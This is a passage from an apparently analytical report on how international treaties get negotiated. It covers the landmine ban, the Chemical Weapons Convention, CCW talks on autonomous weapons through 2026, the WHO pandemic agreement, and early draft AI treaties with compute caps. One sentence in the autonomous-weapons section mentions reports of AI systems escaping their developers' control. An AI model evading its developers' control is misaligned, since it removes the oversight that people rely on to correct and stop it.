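The conference that wrote the final text met in Oslo from September 1 to 18, with Jacob Selebi of South Africa presiding. Only governments that had endorsed the Brussels declaration could take part fully, which kept out states that opposed any ban. If consensus failed, two thirds of the participants could decide. Delegations never needed to vote, but everyone knew they could, so the United States had to persuade the others instead of waiting for them to give way.

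The American government had decided to take part only in August. Its requests would have changed the treaty considerably.

| Subject | What the United States asked for | Treaty adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | An exception for mines defending South Korea | No exceptions |
| Mines packed with anti-tank mines | Permission to keep these anti-personnel mines by treating them as devices that protect the anti-tank mines | Banned |
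| Start of the duties | A larger number of ratifications, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, or an optional delay of nine years | 40 ratifications and no optional delay |
| Withdrawal | A right to leave when supreme national interests require it | Six months' notice, with no exit during an armed conflict |
| Verification | Stronger measures | Yearly reports and fact-finding missions |

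On September 16 the American delegation asked for one more day to find a compromise. It did not find enough support, and on September 17 President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. The American military had insisted on keeping mines for Korea, and Clinton was unwilling to overrule it.

The other governments lost a great deal by refusing, since the United States was the state most able to influence the remaining opponents. But an exception for Korea would have given every other country with a tense border a reason to ask for one. The delay would also have allowed American forces to use mines until about 2006 while other parties were destroying theirs. Accepting the whole list would have produced a treaty closer to the protocol that supporters had just rejected, though a compromise on timing alone might have been worth more thought.

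In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It entered into force on March 1, 1999, less than two and a half years after Axworthy's invitation. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Each party has four years to destroy its stocks and ten years to clear its land, though the parties can extend the deadline for clearance.

The Austrian drafts alone probably don't explain this speed, because a complete ban is easy to write down. The drafts did help keep more than a hundred governments to one proposal while the core group recruited others, but the larger change between May 1996 and September 1997 was in which governments had to agree.

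### One demand, repeated for five years

Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, with Jody Williams as coordinator, and it grew to more than a thousand groups. It called for a ban without exceptions, arguing on humanitarian grounds that mines injure children as well as soldiers and continue to injure people long after a war has ended. Anyone could understand this argument without knowing about arms control, and campaigners could ask any government whether it supported a ban.

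Campaigners brought survivors to the negotiations, piled up thousands of shoes in public squares to represent lost legs, and published lists of "good" and "bad" governments. They also helped build elite consensus on the point that mattered most to defense ministries, whether mines were militarily useful. A 1996 study that the ICRC commissioned from a retired British brigadier concluded that the limited military value of anti-personnel mines did not justify the harm they did to people. Serving and former officers from many countries endorsed the study. In the United States, fifteen retired generals and admirals called for a ban in a newspaper advertisement.

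Diana, Princess of Wales, visited minefields in Angola in January 1997 and survivors in Bosnia that August. Her death on August 31, the day before the Oslo conference opened, drew enormous attention to landmines. By then the draft, the deadline and the coalition were already in place, so at most her death made it harder for governments to weaken the text. Campaigners had built up attention to the issue over years, without a trigger like Chernobyl.

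Bennett found that outside groups very rarely initiate a treaty, which makes the landmine campaign exceptional. The campaign also had advantages that others will lack. It opposed a cheap, old weapon that rich armies could mostly replace, and tens of thousands of survivors could explain what the weapon did.

### States outside the treaty, and states leaving it

Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, both Koreas and the United States did not join the Mine Ban Treaty. These states held most of the world's remaining landmine stocks. More than 160 countries eventually joined and destroyed over 55 million mines.

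Some evidence suggests that the ban also influenced governments that did not join it. Legal exports of anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and most of the countries that had produced them no longer did. The United States did not join the treaty, but in 2014 President Obama's government decided to follow its main rules everywhere except Korea. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, recorded about 9,000 deaths and injuries in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though these figures include casualties from other explosives left behind by war.

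This does not prove that the treaty restrained outsiders. The United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992 and had last used them on any scale in 1991, well before the Ottawa process. American policy has also changed with almost every president since Obama. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the ban. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them for decades. Landmine Monitor counted more than 6,000 casualties again in 2024. The treaty seems to have strengthened restraint among governments that had little need for mines, but to have had much less effect on those that thought they needed them.

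Parties came under the same pressure once they felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice in mid-2025 that they were leaving, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw during a war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

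The withdrawals are a serious argument against making a treaty without the powers whose weapons worry other states. But reaching agreement with Russia under consensus did not solve the problem either, since Russia belongs to the CCW's amended mine protocol and still laid mines in Ukraine.

### Chemical weapons: a treaty finished under consensus

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful comparison because governments completed it inside the Conference on Disarmament, where any member could have blocked it. From 1984 delegations worked on a rolling text. In April of that year the United States submitted a complete draft requiring inspections anywhere on short notice. The Soviet Union rejected this requirement, and for several years the main obstacle was a disagreement that drafting could not resolve.

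Moscow accepted such inspections in principle in 1987. Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 shocked many governments, and the Gulf War of 1991 revived the fear of chemical attack. The United States had wanted to keep a small stock of chemical weapons until every country able to make them had joined. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up this plan and the right to retaliate in kind, and pressed for a treaty within a year.

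By then the rolling text contained most of what governments needed, but also hundreds of brackets and footnotes. In March 1992 Australia presented a complete text without brackets that proposed compromises on the disputed points. Australia called it a "model text", although a government had written it, and it served the purpose of a chair's text. The German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, issued his own clean draft in June and revised it in August. The conference sent it to the UN General Assembly in early September. In January 1993, 130 states signed the convention within three days.

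Governments therefore went from Australia's draft to a finished treaty in only about six months, after eight years of work on the rolling text. Several delegations disliked parts of the treaty, especially the inspections, but none would block something that the United States and Russia both wanted. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks. A ban without the United States and Russia could not have achieved this, because they owned nearly all of those stocks.

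Negotiators with a clean text can thus finish quickly under a consensus rule if the main powers already accept the essential terms. If Australia had offered the same draft in 1985, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have rejected it.

### From a human rights report to a rolling text

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human operator stepping in. A UN investigator, Christof Heyns, raised the danger in a report to the Human Rights Council in 2013, and discussions in the CCW began the following year, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation explained in an interview with Goldberg. A formal group of governmental experts replaced the informal meetings in 2017 and adopted eleven general principles in 2019. In 2023 the CCW's members asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, without deciding what kind of instrument this should be.

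Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group and put forward a rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous* lists the version of November 26, 2024, and five later full or partial revisions by September 2025. In January 2026 he also briefed organizations and states outside the convention on his latest changes (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

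The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the expert group's December 18 version, has five parts. It first describes the weapons, then states that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to them. The longest part would prohibit the use of any autonomous weapon that cannot comply with this law or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. States should also restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. They should ensure that people can switch a system off in time and that it cannot significantly change its own mission. The last two parts cover testing, legal review, training and responsibility.

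Only one phrase in the document was still in brackets, but the group had agreed on this much by leaving out the hardest question. The document's first paragraph states that the text does not prejudge the nature of the instrument, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted voluntary guidelines could both accept most of the wording.

Many of the prohibitions also repeat duties that states already have, such as the duty not to attack civilians with any weapon. The limits on targets, time and area would add more, but the text introduces them with "should".

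### What survived the final session

*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported doubts on September 4, 2026, the last scheduled day of the expert talks, that the group would agree on anything. The delegates stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and adopted a report in the early hours of September 5. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) put the number of countries backing the text at 128, the convention's whole membership.

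According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats had spent about 15 hours in closed session on the draft and brought far more lawyers than the other delegations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what disappeared from the draft. The comparison below draws on both accounts, the December text, and the chair's explanation, as recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day.

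| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in | Systems "capable of" this, whatever their main purpose |
| Human judgment and control | Needed to comply with international law | Kept, but only for international humanitarian law |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | Removed |
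| Ethics | States should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability | None of these words | Removed, after appearing in a later draft |
| Human checks on certain targets | A person assesses the legal obligations | Removed, according to the Washington Post's sources |

The definition survived better than the safeguards. The chairman recorded that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to define a system by what it was designed for or by its primary function. Leaving out those criteria avoids the gap that the word "primarily" had left in the 1996 landmine protocol. He also explained that a system may fall outside the definition if soldiers choose the particular enemy formation it attacks, but is covered if it chooses its own targets within a broad category.

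Turkey's statement in the same session shows how far a government can limit its commitment while joining consensus. Its delegate praised the text as a solid basis for future work but put on record that it created no new obligations, that "must" referred only to duties each state already had, and that the group's work should not be a step toward a binding treaty. The text was therefore a much less advanced draft than its support from 128 countries suggests, because states could accept its wording as long as it did not bind them.

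### Counting the supporters

Support for negotiations grew quickly during the last year of the talks. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) called a highlight of the session. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

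Løvold cites a higher figure of 130 countries that support a new treaty in some forum, in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). On October 29, 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to begin negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as he reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

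The figures measure different commitments. The October resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be legally binding, and a government can vote for a resolution in New York without committing itself to much. The 70 CCW members that had said they were ready to negotiate a binding text are a better guide to how many governments might join a serious process. For comparison, 97 governments had signed the Brussels declaration before the Oslo conference on landmines.

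Campaigners pushed to turn this support into a decision. At a forum in New York on September 23, ministers from several countries called for talks to begin in November. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, sponsored the forum with six governments and several international bodies, and describes it in *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). The forum's message was that machines must never make life-and-death decisions. Nigeria's defense minister, Christopher Musa, added that the rules should assure states that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests.

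A survey published with the Future of Life Institute found that 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The result leaves little doubt that people generally favour such a treaty, but it doesn't show how much they care, and the institute is a campaigning organisation. AI weapons are also harder for campaigners to explain than landmines, because a landmine survivor can show her injuries, while few victims of a drone strike will ever know whether a person or a computer chose them as targets.

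### Seven states ask for a mandate

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the CCW's November review conference open negotiations on a new protocol. Delegates would meet for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft that year. The seven states had prepared a negotiating mandate rather than a treaty. Their proposal referred to the elements agreed in September as the starting point and contained no prohibitions of its own.

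Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower version on October 23. His text allowed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. This was a sensible attempt to find a compromise early, and a clear majority backed a similar proposal in the first days of the conference. But it was a compromise between states that wanted a treaty soon and states that wanted one a little later, and the United States and Russia did not want one at all.

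### The word "negotiate"

The conference opened in Geneva on November 16. By Thursday evening, all the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Some states had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

A text that appeared on Friday afternoon called for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework convention. That evening and overnight, supporters gave up one point after another. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and a later draft dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions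 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the draft contained neither.

The Russian head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected a tactic Putnam described, in which a negotiator pretends to have a small win-set (the range of deals that would be accepted at home) so that others concede. Supporters of negotiations could not check the claim, and their only threat was to leave the forum, which they were not yet ready to do.

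On November 21, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The expert group may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

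The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, because states are now to write an instrument rather than only its elements. But the ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026), and its judgment seems to fit the week's events better. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* notes that nearly 100 countries had spoken for talks on a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026), but the mandate they obtained allows the same few opponents to block a treaty again in 2028.

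Supporters had prepared an agreed definition and a largely finished text, and they had a core group, a large coalition and strong public support. The issue was also becoming more prominent, with reports of autonomous weapons killing civilians in Ukraine and of AI systems escaping their developers' control, which the ICRC cited as a reason for urgency. Even so, supporters could not get two governments to accept the word "negotiate".

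### What Russia and the United States object to

Russia and the United States both oppose a binding instrument and have said they prefer open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Israel as the third main obstacle. Russian delegations have long argued that existing law is sufficient and that new rules could hinder civilian technology. American delegations have argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians. The Pentagon's own policy, updated in January 2023, requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

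The claim that existing law is sufficient has some merit, because much of the rolling text repeats that law. A treaty that only restated existing duties would achieve little. But it would also demand little of the two governments, so they would have had little reason to send so many lawyers to weaken it. They probably worry about the provisions that go further, such as limits on the area and duration of an attack, and about other countries using the treaty to judge their conduct.

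American claims about accuracy may prove right for some weapons. A defensive system that shoots down missiles at sea poses little danger to civilians, and human operators make terrible mistakes. This is a good reason to write careful exceptions but a much weaker one to refuse all binding rules, because the draft would permit autonomous weapons that people can control and use lawfully.

The objection about military advantage is harder to answer. Each power fears that a rival will field faster weapons, and nobody has a convincing way to verify a limit on software. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that does not, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union could count chemical shells and inspect factories. A better draft is unlikely to change the two governments' position until they value limits on each other's weapons more than their own freedom to develop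 them.

### Leaving the forum after all

Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. One route is the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations and adopt a treaty by vote. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is an encouraging precedent. On March 28, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text, and its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on April 2. This took only five days because states had already negotiated the entire treaty.

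Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have no comparable text. The September report is a list of elements that opponents of a treaty helped to weaken. The December rolling text is stronger, and a group of mostly Latin American states submitted a full draft protocol in 2023. Governments would still have to negotiate over both.

A coalition could also hold its own conferences, as Canada and its partners did. Norway began such a process on cluster munitions in early 2007, a few months after the CCW's member states failed to agree on negotiations, and governments adopted a ban in May 2008. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said in September 2026 that her country was ready to work with all states willing to negotiate.

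Outside the CCW, a coalition could restore the safeguards that the United States and Russia removed and could finish within a year or two. Both countries would almost certainly stay out, and some of their allies might hesitate to join without them. The landmine ban could do much good without the great powers because most mines lay in countries that were willing to join and clear them. The benefits of a ban on autonomous weapons would depend much more on the few states that develop the most advanced ones, although a treaty without those states could still slow exports and keep the weapons out of many smaller armies.

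The great powers can also deal with each other directly, as Trump and Xi did in their November 2026 understanding on military AI. Although this approach leaves out the countries most likely to suffer from the weapons, it involves two governments able to limit them.

The two-year mandate makes leaving harder in the short term, because hesitant governments can now say that the CCW should finish its work first. If supporters stay until 2028 without preparing a separate treaty, Russia and the United States will have little reason to concede anything. Supporters could instead attend the sessions in Geneva while a core group negotiates a complete text outside the CCW, which they could take to the General Assembly if either government objects again.

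## Pandemics: the health regulations of 2005 and the agreement of 2025

A single government cannot block a treaty in the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO's assembly, where each member state has one vote, can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. It can also adopt regulations against the spread of disease, which bind every member that does not opt out in time. Governments still try hard to reach consensus, but a holdout has much less power in the WHO than in the talks on autonomous weapons.

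Governments have reached pandemic agreements at very different speeds. They adopted new health regulations in May 2005, about two years after the SARS outbreak. After COVID-19 appeared, they took more than five years to adopt the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and in late 2026 states still could not sign it. WHO had already been revising the regulations for eight years when SARS appeared, whereas leaders had no draft text when they called for a pandemic treaty in 2021. Preparation is an obvious explanation, but the treaty also placed much greater demands on rich countries and drug companies.

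### Eight years of work before SARS

In the early 1990s, the International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments often failed to report even these, partly because other countries tended to respond with excessive trade and travel bans. WHO could act only on reports from the government concerned. In May 1995 the assembly asked WHO's staff to revise the regulations.

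The first draft of the revised regulations, in early 1998, would have required governments to report syndromes, such as acute respiratory illness or hemorrhagic fever, without waiting for a diagnosis. Fidler (2004) reports in *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations* that the draft did not win wide approval. Field tests also went badly, because syndromes were difficult to report and WHO could not attach fixed control measures to them. By February 2001 WHO had dropped the idea and proposed instead that governments report every urgent health risk of international concern. The target date for finishing the revision slipped from 1998 to 1999, then to 2000, 2003 and 2004.

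The years of revision gave officials time to discard a bad rule before it became law. WHO also started working in the new way before the new regulations were ready. From 1997 it built a network that collected reports of outbreaks from many sources besides governments, and between January 1998 and March 2002 the network investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries. The network's success may have slowed the revision, since WHO seemed to manage without new regulations.

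SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, spread from southern China in early 2003, infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800. The old regulations did not cover it, so WHO relied on its network instead. David Heymann, who led WHO's work on infectious diseases at the time, recalled at the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that the network had proved useful. In May 2003 the assembly told WHO to have a final draft ready for 2005, and WHO released a complete draft in January 2004. Most of the draft's main ideas predated the outbreak.

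| Subject | Proposed before SARS | Regulations adopted in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments must report | Syndromes (1998), then any urgent international health risk (2001) | Any event that may be an international health emergency |
| Sources WHO may use | Governments and others (1998) | The same, but WHO must ask the government to verify the report |
| Restraints on trade and travel bans | Binding arbitration (1998), then WHO recommendations (2002) | WHO recommendations, which are not binding |
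| National health systems | Minimum capacity to detect outbreaks and respond (2002) | The same, with five years to build it |

SARS mainly gave governments a deadline and a better idea of what they were agreeing to. During the outbreak, they had watched WHO use unofficial reports and advise travelers. They still needed three negotiating sessions. More than 500 delegates from over 150 states met in November 2004 but did not finish. The chair, Mary Whelan of Ireland, then issued a chair's text because, as she explained in WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), a very large number of members had asked for one.

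Delegates settled the last points at 4:15 a.m. on May 14, 2005, according to a US cable that Scoop published, and the assembly adopted the regulations nine days later. WHO's director-general, Lee Jong-wook, called the process long and difficult and put its cost at about $10 million (Khor, 2005, *WHA adopts landmark International Health Regulations*).

Late in the negotiations, the United States wanted any government that suspected a deliberate release of a biological, chemical or radioactive agent to give WHO samples as well as information. Brazil and Iran objected, and the final text requires only information. Negotiators finished in 2005 partly because they left out sample sharing, which later held up the pandemic treaty.

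The regulations entered into force in June 2007 without any ratifications. But the long preparation had one clear drawback. *The Containment Bias of the WHO IHRs* examines 76 documents from the revision and finds that they consistently treated prevention as stopping the spread of disease and neglected how pathogens jump from animals to people. This assumption dated from the nineteenth century, and ten years of redrafting did not remove it. The agreement of 2025 does cover transmission from animals to people.

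### A call for a treaty without a text

On March 30, 2021, more than twenty national leaders, including those of Britain, France and Germany, published an article calling for a pandemic treaty. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders did not sign it. The article named goals but contained no provisions. Experts soon offered more detail, including ten recommendations for a new convention published in *The Lancet* that May, but these were not written as treaty articles. *New report calls for updated International Health Regulations* (Campbell White, 2021) summarizes them.

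A working group of member states spent the rest of the year reviewing what had gone wrong. On December 1, 2021, a special session of the assembly created an Intergovernmental Negotiating Body with a deadline of May 2024. Its officers circulated outlines in 2022 and published the first full draft on February 1, 2023. Governments had taken eight months after the leaders' call to agree on a mandate, and the draft took another fourteen.

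The negotiators missed their deadline in May 2024, and the assembly gave them up to another year. They agreed on a text in April 2025 by leaving the rules on sharing pathogens and benefits for a later annex (Malay Mail, *Pandemic treaty talks deadlocked, leaving world 'largely unprepared', WHO warned*, 2026). Slovakia, whose prime minister opposed the agreement, insisted on a vote in committee on May 19. In that vote, 124 countries were in favor, none were against, and eleven abstained, including Iran, Italy, Poland and Russia. The full assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

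### Samples in return for vaccines

Companies need samples of a new pathogen, or at least its genetic sequence, to develop tests, vaccines and treatments. Many outbreaks begin in poor countries, while most of the companies are in rich ones. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days other governments banned travelers from southern Africa. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any COVID-19 vaccine. Developing countries concluded that they should not share pathogens again without a guaranteed return.

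They also wanted companies to share the technology for making vaccines locally. Rich countries insisted that any transfer be voluntary, and this was one of the last disputes of April 2025. The final text largely gave the companies what they wanted, since it provides for transfers "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken.

The agreement is more ambitious on medical products. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would make about 20 percent of its vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. The draft of February 2023 already contained much the same numbers. Negotiators have taken longer to decide who must promise what before getting access to a pathogen.

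Developing countries want every user of samples or sequences to register and sign an enforceable contract with WHO. Rich countries have resisted such contracts and pressed for rapid and, in some versions, anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Several European governments argue that compulsory sharing could discourage research, and they propose a mix of binding and voluntary terms, as LiFO's *Ο κόσμος «απροετοίμαστος» για την επόμενη πανδημία καθώς οι χώρες δεν συμφωνούν* reports.

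The argument for open access has some merit. Chinese scientists posted the coronavirus's genetic sequence online in January 2020, and the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. More people would have died if a slow registration process had delayed this work. But contracts need not cause delay if companies sign standard ones before an outbreak. The developing countries' worry is harder to answer, because once a sequence is public, the country that supplied it has nothing left to bargain with.

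*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the Africa Group's proposal for a "federated model", in which countries or regions would keep the samples and data. A manufacturer would have to accept their terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. This would give poor countries more control, but a company might have to deal with several data holders at once during a fast outbreak.

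Governments also disagree about whether companies must set products aside in health emergencies short of a pandemic, what licenses they must grant, and how much they should pay. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should handle them. A few delegations thought the stakes were no reason to rush.

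The assembly originally wanted the annex by May 2026. Negotiators missed that date too, and a ninth round of talks ended on November 13, 2026, without a final text. The co-chairs spoke of significant progress, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March 2027. Governments have promised to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). States cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex. The agreement then enters into force 30 days after 60 states ratify it, so it is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

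### Would an earlier draft have settled it?

Negotiators had an earlier text on part of this problem. Around the beginning of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under the framework, companies that receive influenza samples through WHO's laboratories sign a contract. In these contracts, vaccine makers typically promise WHO at least a tenth of the vaccine they produce in a flu pandemic, some donated and some at affordable prices.

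The pandemic treaty's 20 percent is clearly related to this formula, but the framework did not settle the harder question of how to bind companies that use only genetic sequences. Its contracts apply when a laboratory hands over a physical sample. A company that can design a vaccine from a sequence on the internet may never need the sample, and so may never be asked to sign a contract. WHO's members discussed this gap for years before COVID-19 without closing it.

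A complete treaty draft in March 2021 would probably not have closed it either. Rich countries were then buying most of the world's vaccine supply, and several opposed a proposal from India and South Africa to suspend vaccine patents. They were unlikely to accept binding duties on their companies. Public fear of the virus made their governments want doses for their own people first, so in Putnam's terms the trigger may have reduced their win-sets on this subject.

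An early draft could still have helped with the rest of the agreement. Governments disagreed less about monitoring diseases or training health workers, so they might have finished those parts in 2022 or 2023 and deliberately postponed the annex. The ozone negotiators did something similar in 1985, signing a convention and setting a date for the protocol. But states could sign the ozone convention immediately, whereas they cannot sign the pandemic treaty until its annex is finished. That condition protects developing countries, because rich governments cannot bring the parts they want into force and then abandon the talks on sharing, but it also keeps every other provision from taking effect.

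### Amending the regulations

Governments also amended the 2005 regulations while they negotiated the treaty. The United States proposed changes in January 2022, and the assembly opened the process to all members that May. Governments submitted about 300 amendments. A working group met eight times, and the assembly adopted the result by consensus on June 1, 2024, in the same session at which governments missed their deadline for the treaty.

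| | Regulations of 2005 | Amendments of 2024 | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text when the outbreak began | Old regulations, and proposals for most of the new ones | The regulations of 2005 | None |
| Outbreak to adoption | 26 months | 52 months | 64 months |
| Mandate to adoption | 24 months, counting from the new deadline set in 2003 | 24 months | 41 months |
| States bound | All that do not opt out | All that do not opt out | Those that ratify |
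| Entry into force | June 2007 | September 2025 for most states | Not yet open for signature |

(The table counts from WHO's global alert on SARS in March 2003 and its declaration of a COVID-19 emergency in January 2020.)

Both changes to the existing regulations took two years from the mandate, while the new treaty took almost three and a half. Changes to the regulations can also enter into force more easily than a new treaty. In 2022 governments amended the regulations to cut the time before future changes take effect from 24 months to 12.

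A standing text probably did save time, but some of the gap in speed between the amendments and the treaty arose because negotiators could leave the most demanding commitments for the treaty. The amendments created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help governments carry out the regulations, and added equity as a principle and a mechanism for coordinating finance. They do not require any company to give up vaccines. Disagreements between rich and poor countries kept at least one proposal out of the final text, according to NUS Centre for International Law (2024). Third World Network's *The Road to IHR Reform* describes rich countries pressing to weaken the wording on equity, though the organization supports the developing countries' demands.

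### Attention after COVID-19

American polls show how quickly the subject lost urgency. In January 2021, 78 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the coronavirus should be a top priority for the president and Congress. That fell to 60 percent in January 2022, shortly before the negotiating body first met, and to 26 percent in January 2023, just before its first full draft appeared. The American public was thus in the later stages of Downs's issue-attention cycle when governments began bargaining over actual articles. Some of this decline was reasonable, since vaccines had made the disease less dangerous. Opinion in other countries may have moved differently.

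International aid for health followed a similar path, peaking at about $80 billion in 2021 and falling to about $39 billion in 2025, according to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle. Aid is a rougher measure of attention, because the peak included emergency spending on COVID-19 and much of the latest drop came from American cuts to foreign aid in general.

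Later reminders of the danger did little to speed the talks. In May 2026 the assembly failed to complete the annex, even while WHO was responding to a new Ebola outbreak. That September, heads of state and government at the United Nations called for the negotiations to be concluded, but the next round produced no final text. Apparently, a new outbreak can leave governments' views of a fair exchange unchanged.

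Negotiators also leave when talks run long. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who co-chaired the last stage of the treaty negotiations, warned that delay would mean losing the diplomats and health experts who had been there at the start. In the same interview, reported in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), former Ethiopian health minister Lia Tadesse said that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts while African countries might have one or two. The Africa Group made up for this by coordinating its 47 members. Amprou herself returned in November 2026 to co-chair the talks on the annex.

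### The campaign over sovereignty

Opponents had years to organize against texts that were still changing. Their main claim was that WHO would gain power to impose lockdowns or vaccination on countries. In Britain, more than 150,000 people signed a petition asking the government not to join any pandemic treaty without a referendum, and Parliament debated it in April 2023. In May 2024, all 49 Republican US senators asked President Biden to withdraw his support for the treaty and the amendments, and to submit any treaty to the Senate for approval.

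The final texts do not support the claim about lockdowns. Under Article 22 of the agreement, WHO cannot order lockdowns or vaccination, and its recommendations under the regulations remain advice. But one proposed amendment would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of those recommendations. Negotiators dropped it, but campaigners went on citing it, and supporters had no finished treaty to cite in reply. Parliaments and the public cannot scrutinize drafts unless they are published, but publication also lets opponents campaign against the worst proposal anyone has made.

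The message has since changed. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, acknowledges Article 22 and objects instead that Canadian members of parliament could debate the treaty but not vote on ratification. This complaint is more serious, but it applies to Canada's treaty procedure in general.

The campaign probably did not cause most of the delay, since the main dispute was between governments that wanted an agreement. It had more effect on which countries take part. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and stop negotiating, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Amprou counted the American departure among the tensions that had disrupted the treaty talks, yet the remaining countries agreed on a text within three months of Trump's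 order. The American absence may do more harm to the annex, because many of the companies WHO would need to sign contracts with are American.

In July 2025 the United States also rejected the 2024 amendments, citing its sovereignty, although its own proposals had started the process. It only had to send a letter to opt out.

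## Draft treaties on advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have written several draft treaties on advanced AI, but no major power has asked for any of them. By contrast, national leaders had no text to start from when they called for a pandemic treaty in 2021. The AI drafts are all model texts or outlines, though some are complete, including a withdrawal clause. Those that set numerical limits go out of date much faster than a text on landmines or reactor accidents would.

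### Who wrote the drafts

Miotti (2023) wrote one of the first complete draft treaties in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while working at the AI company Conjecture. Its fourteen articles are based on a compute threshold, a limit on the computing operations used to train an AI system. States would ban systems above 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21. The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a system can do, but developers can calculate it before training, when nobody can yet reliably predict the system's abilities.

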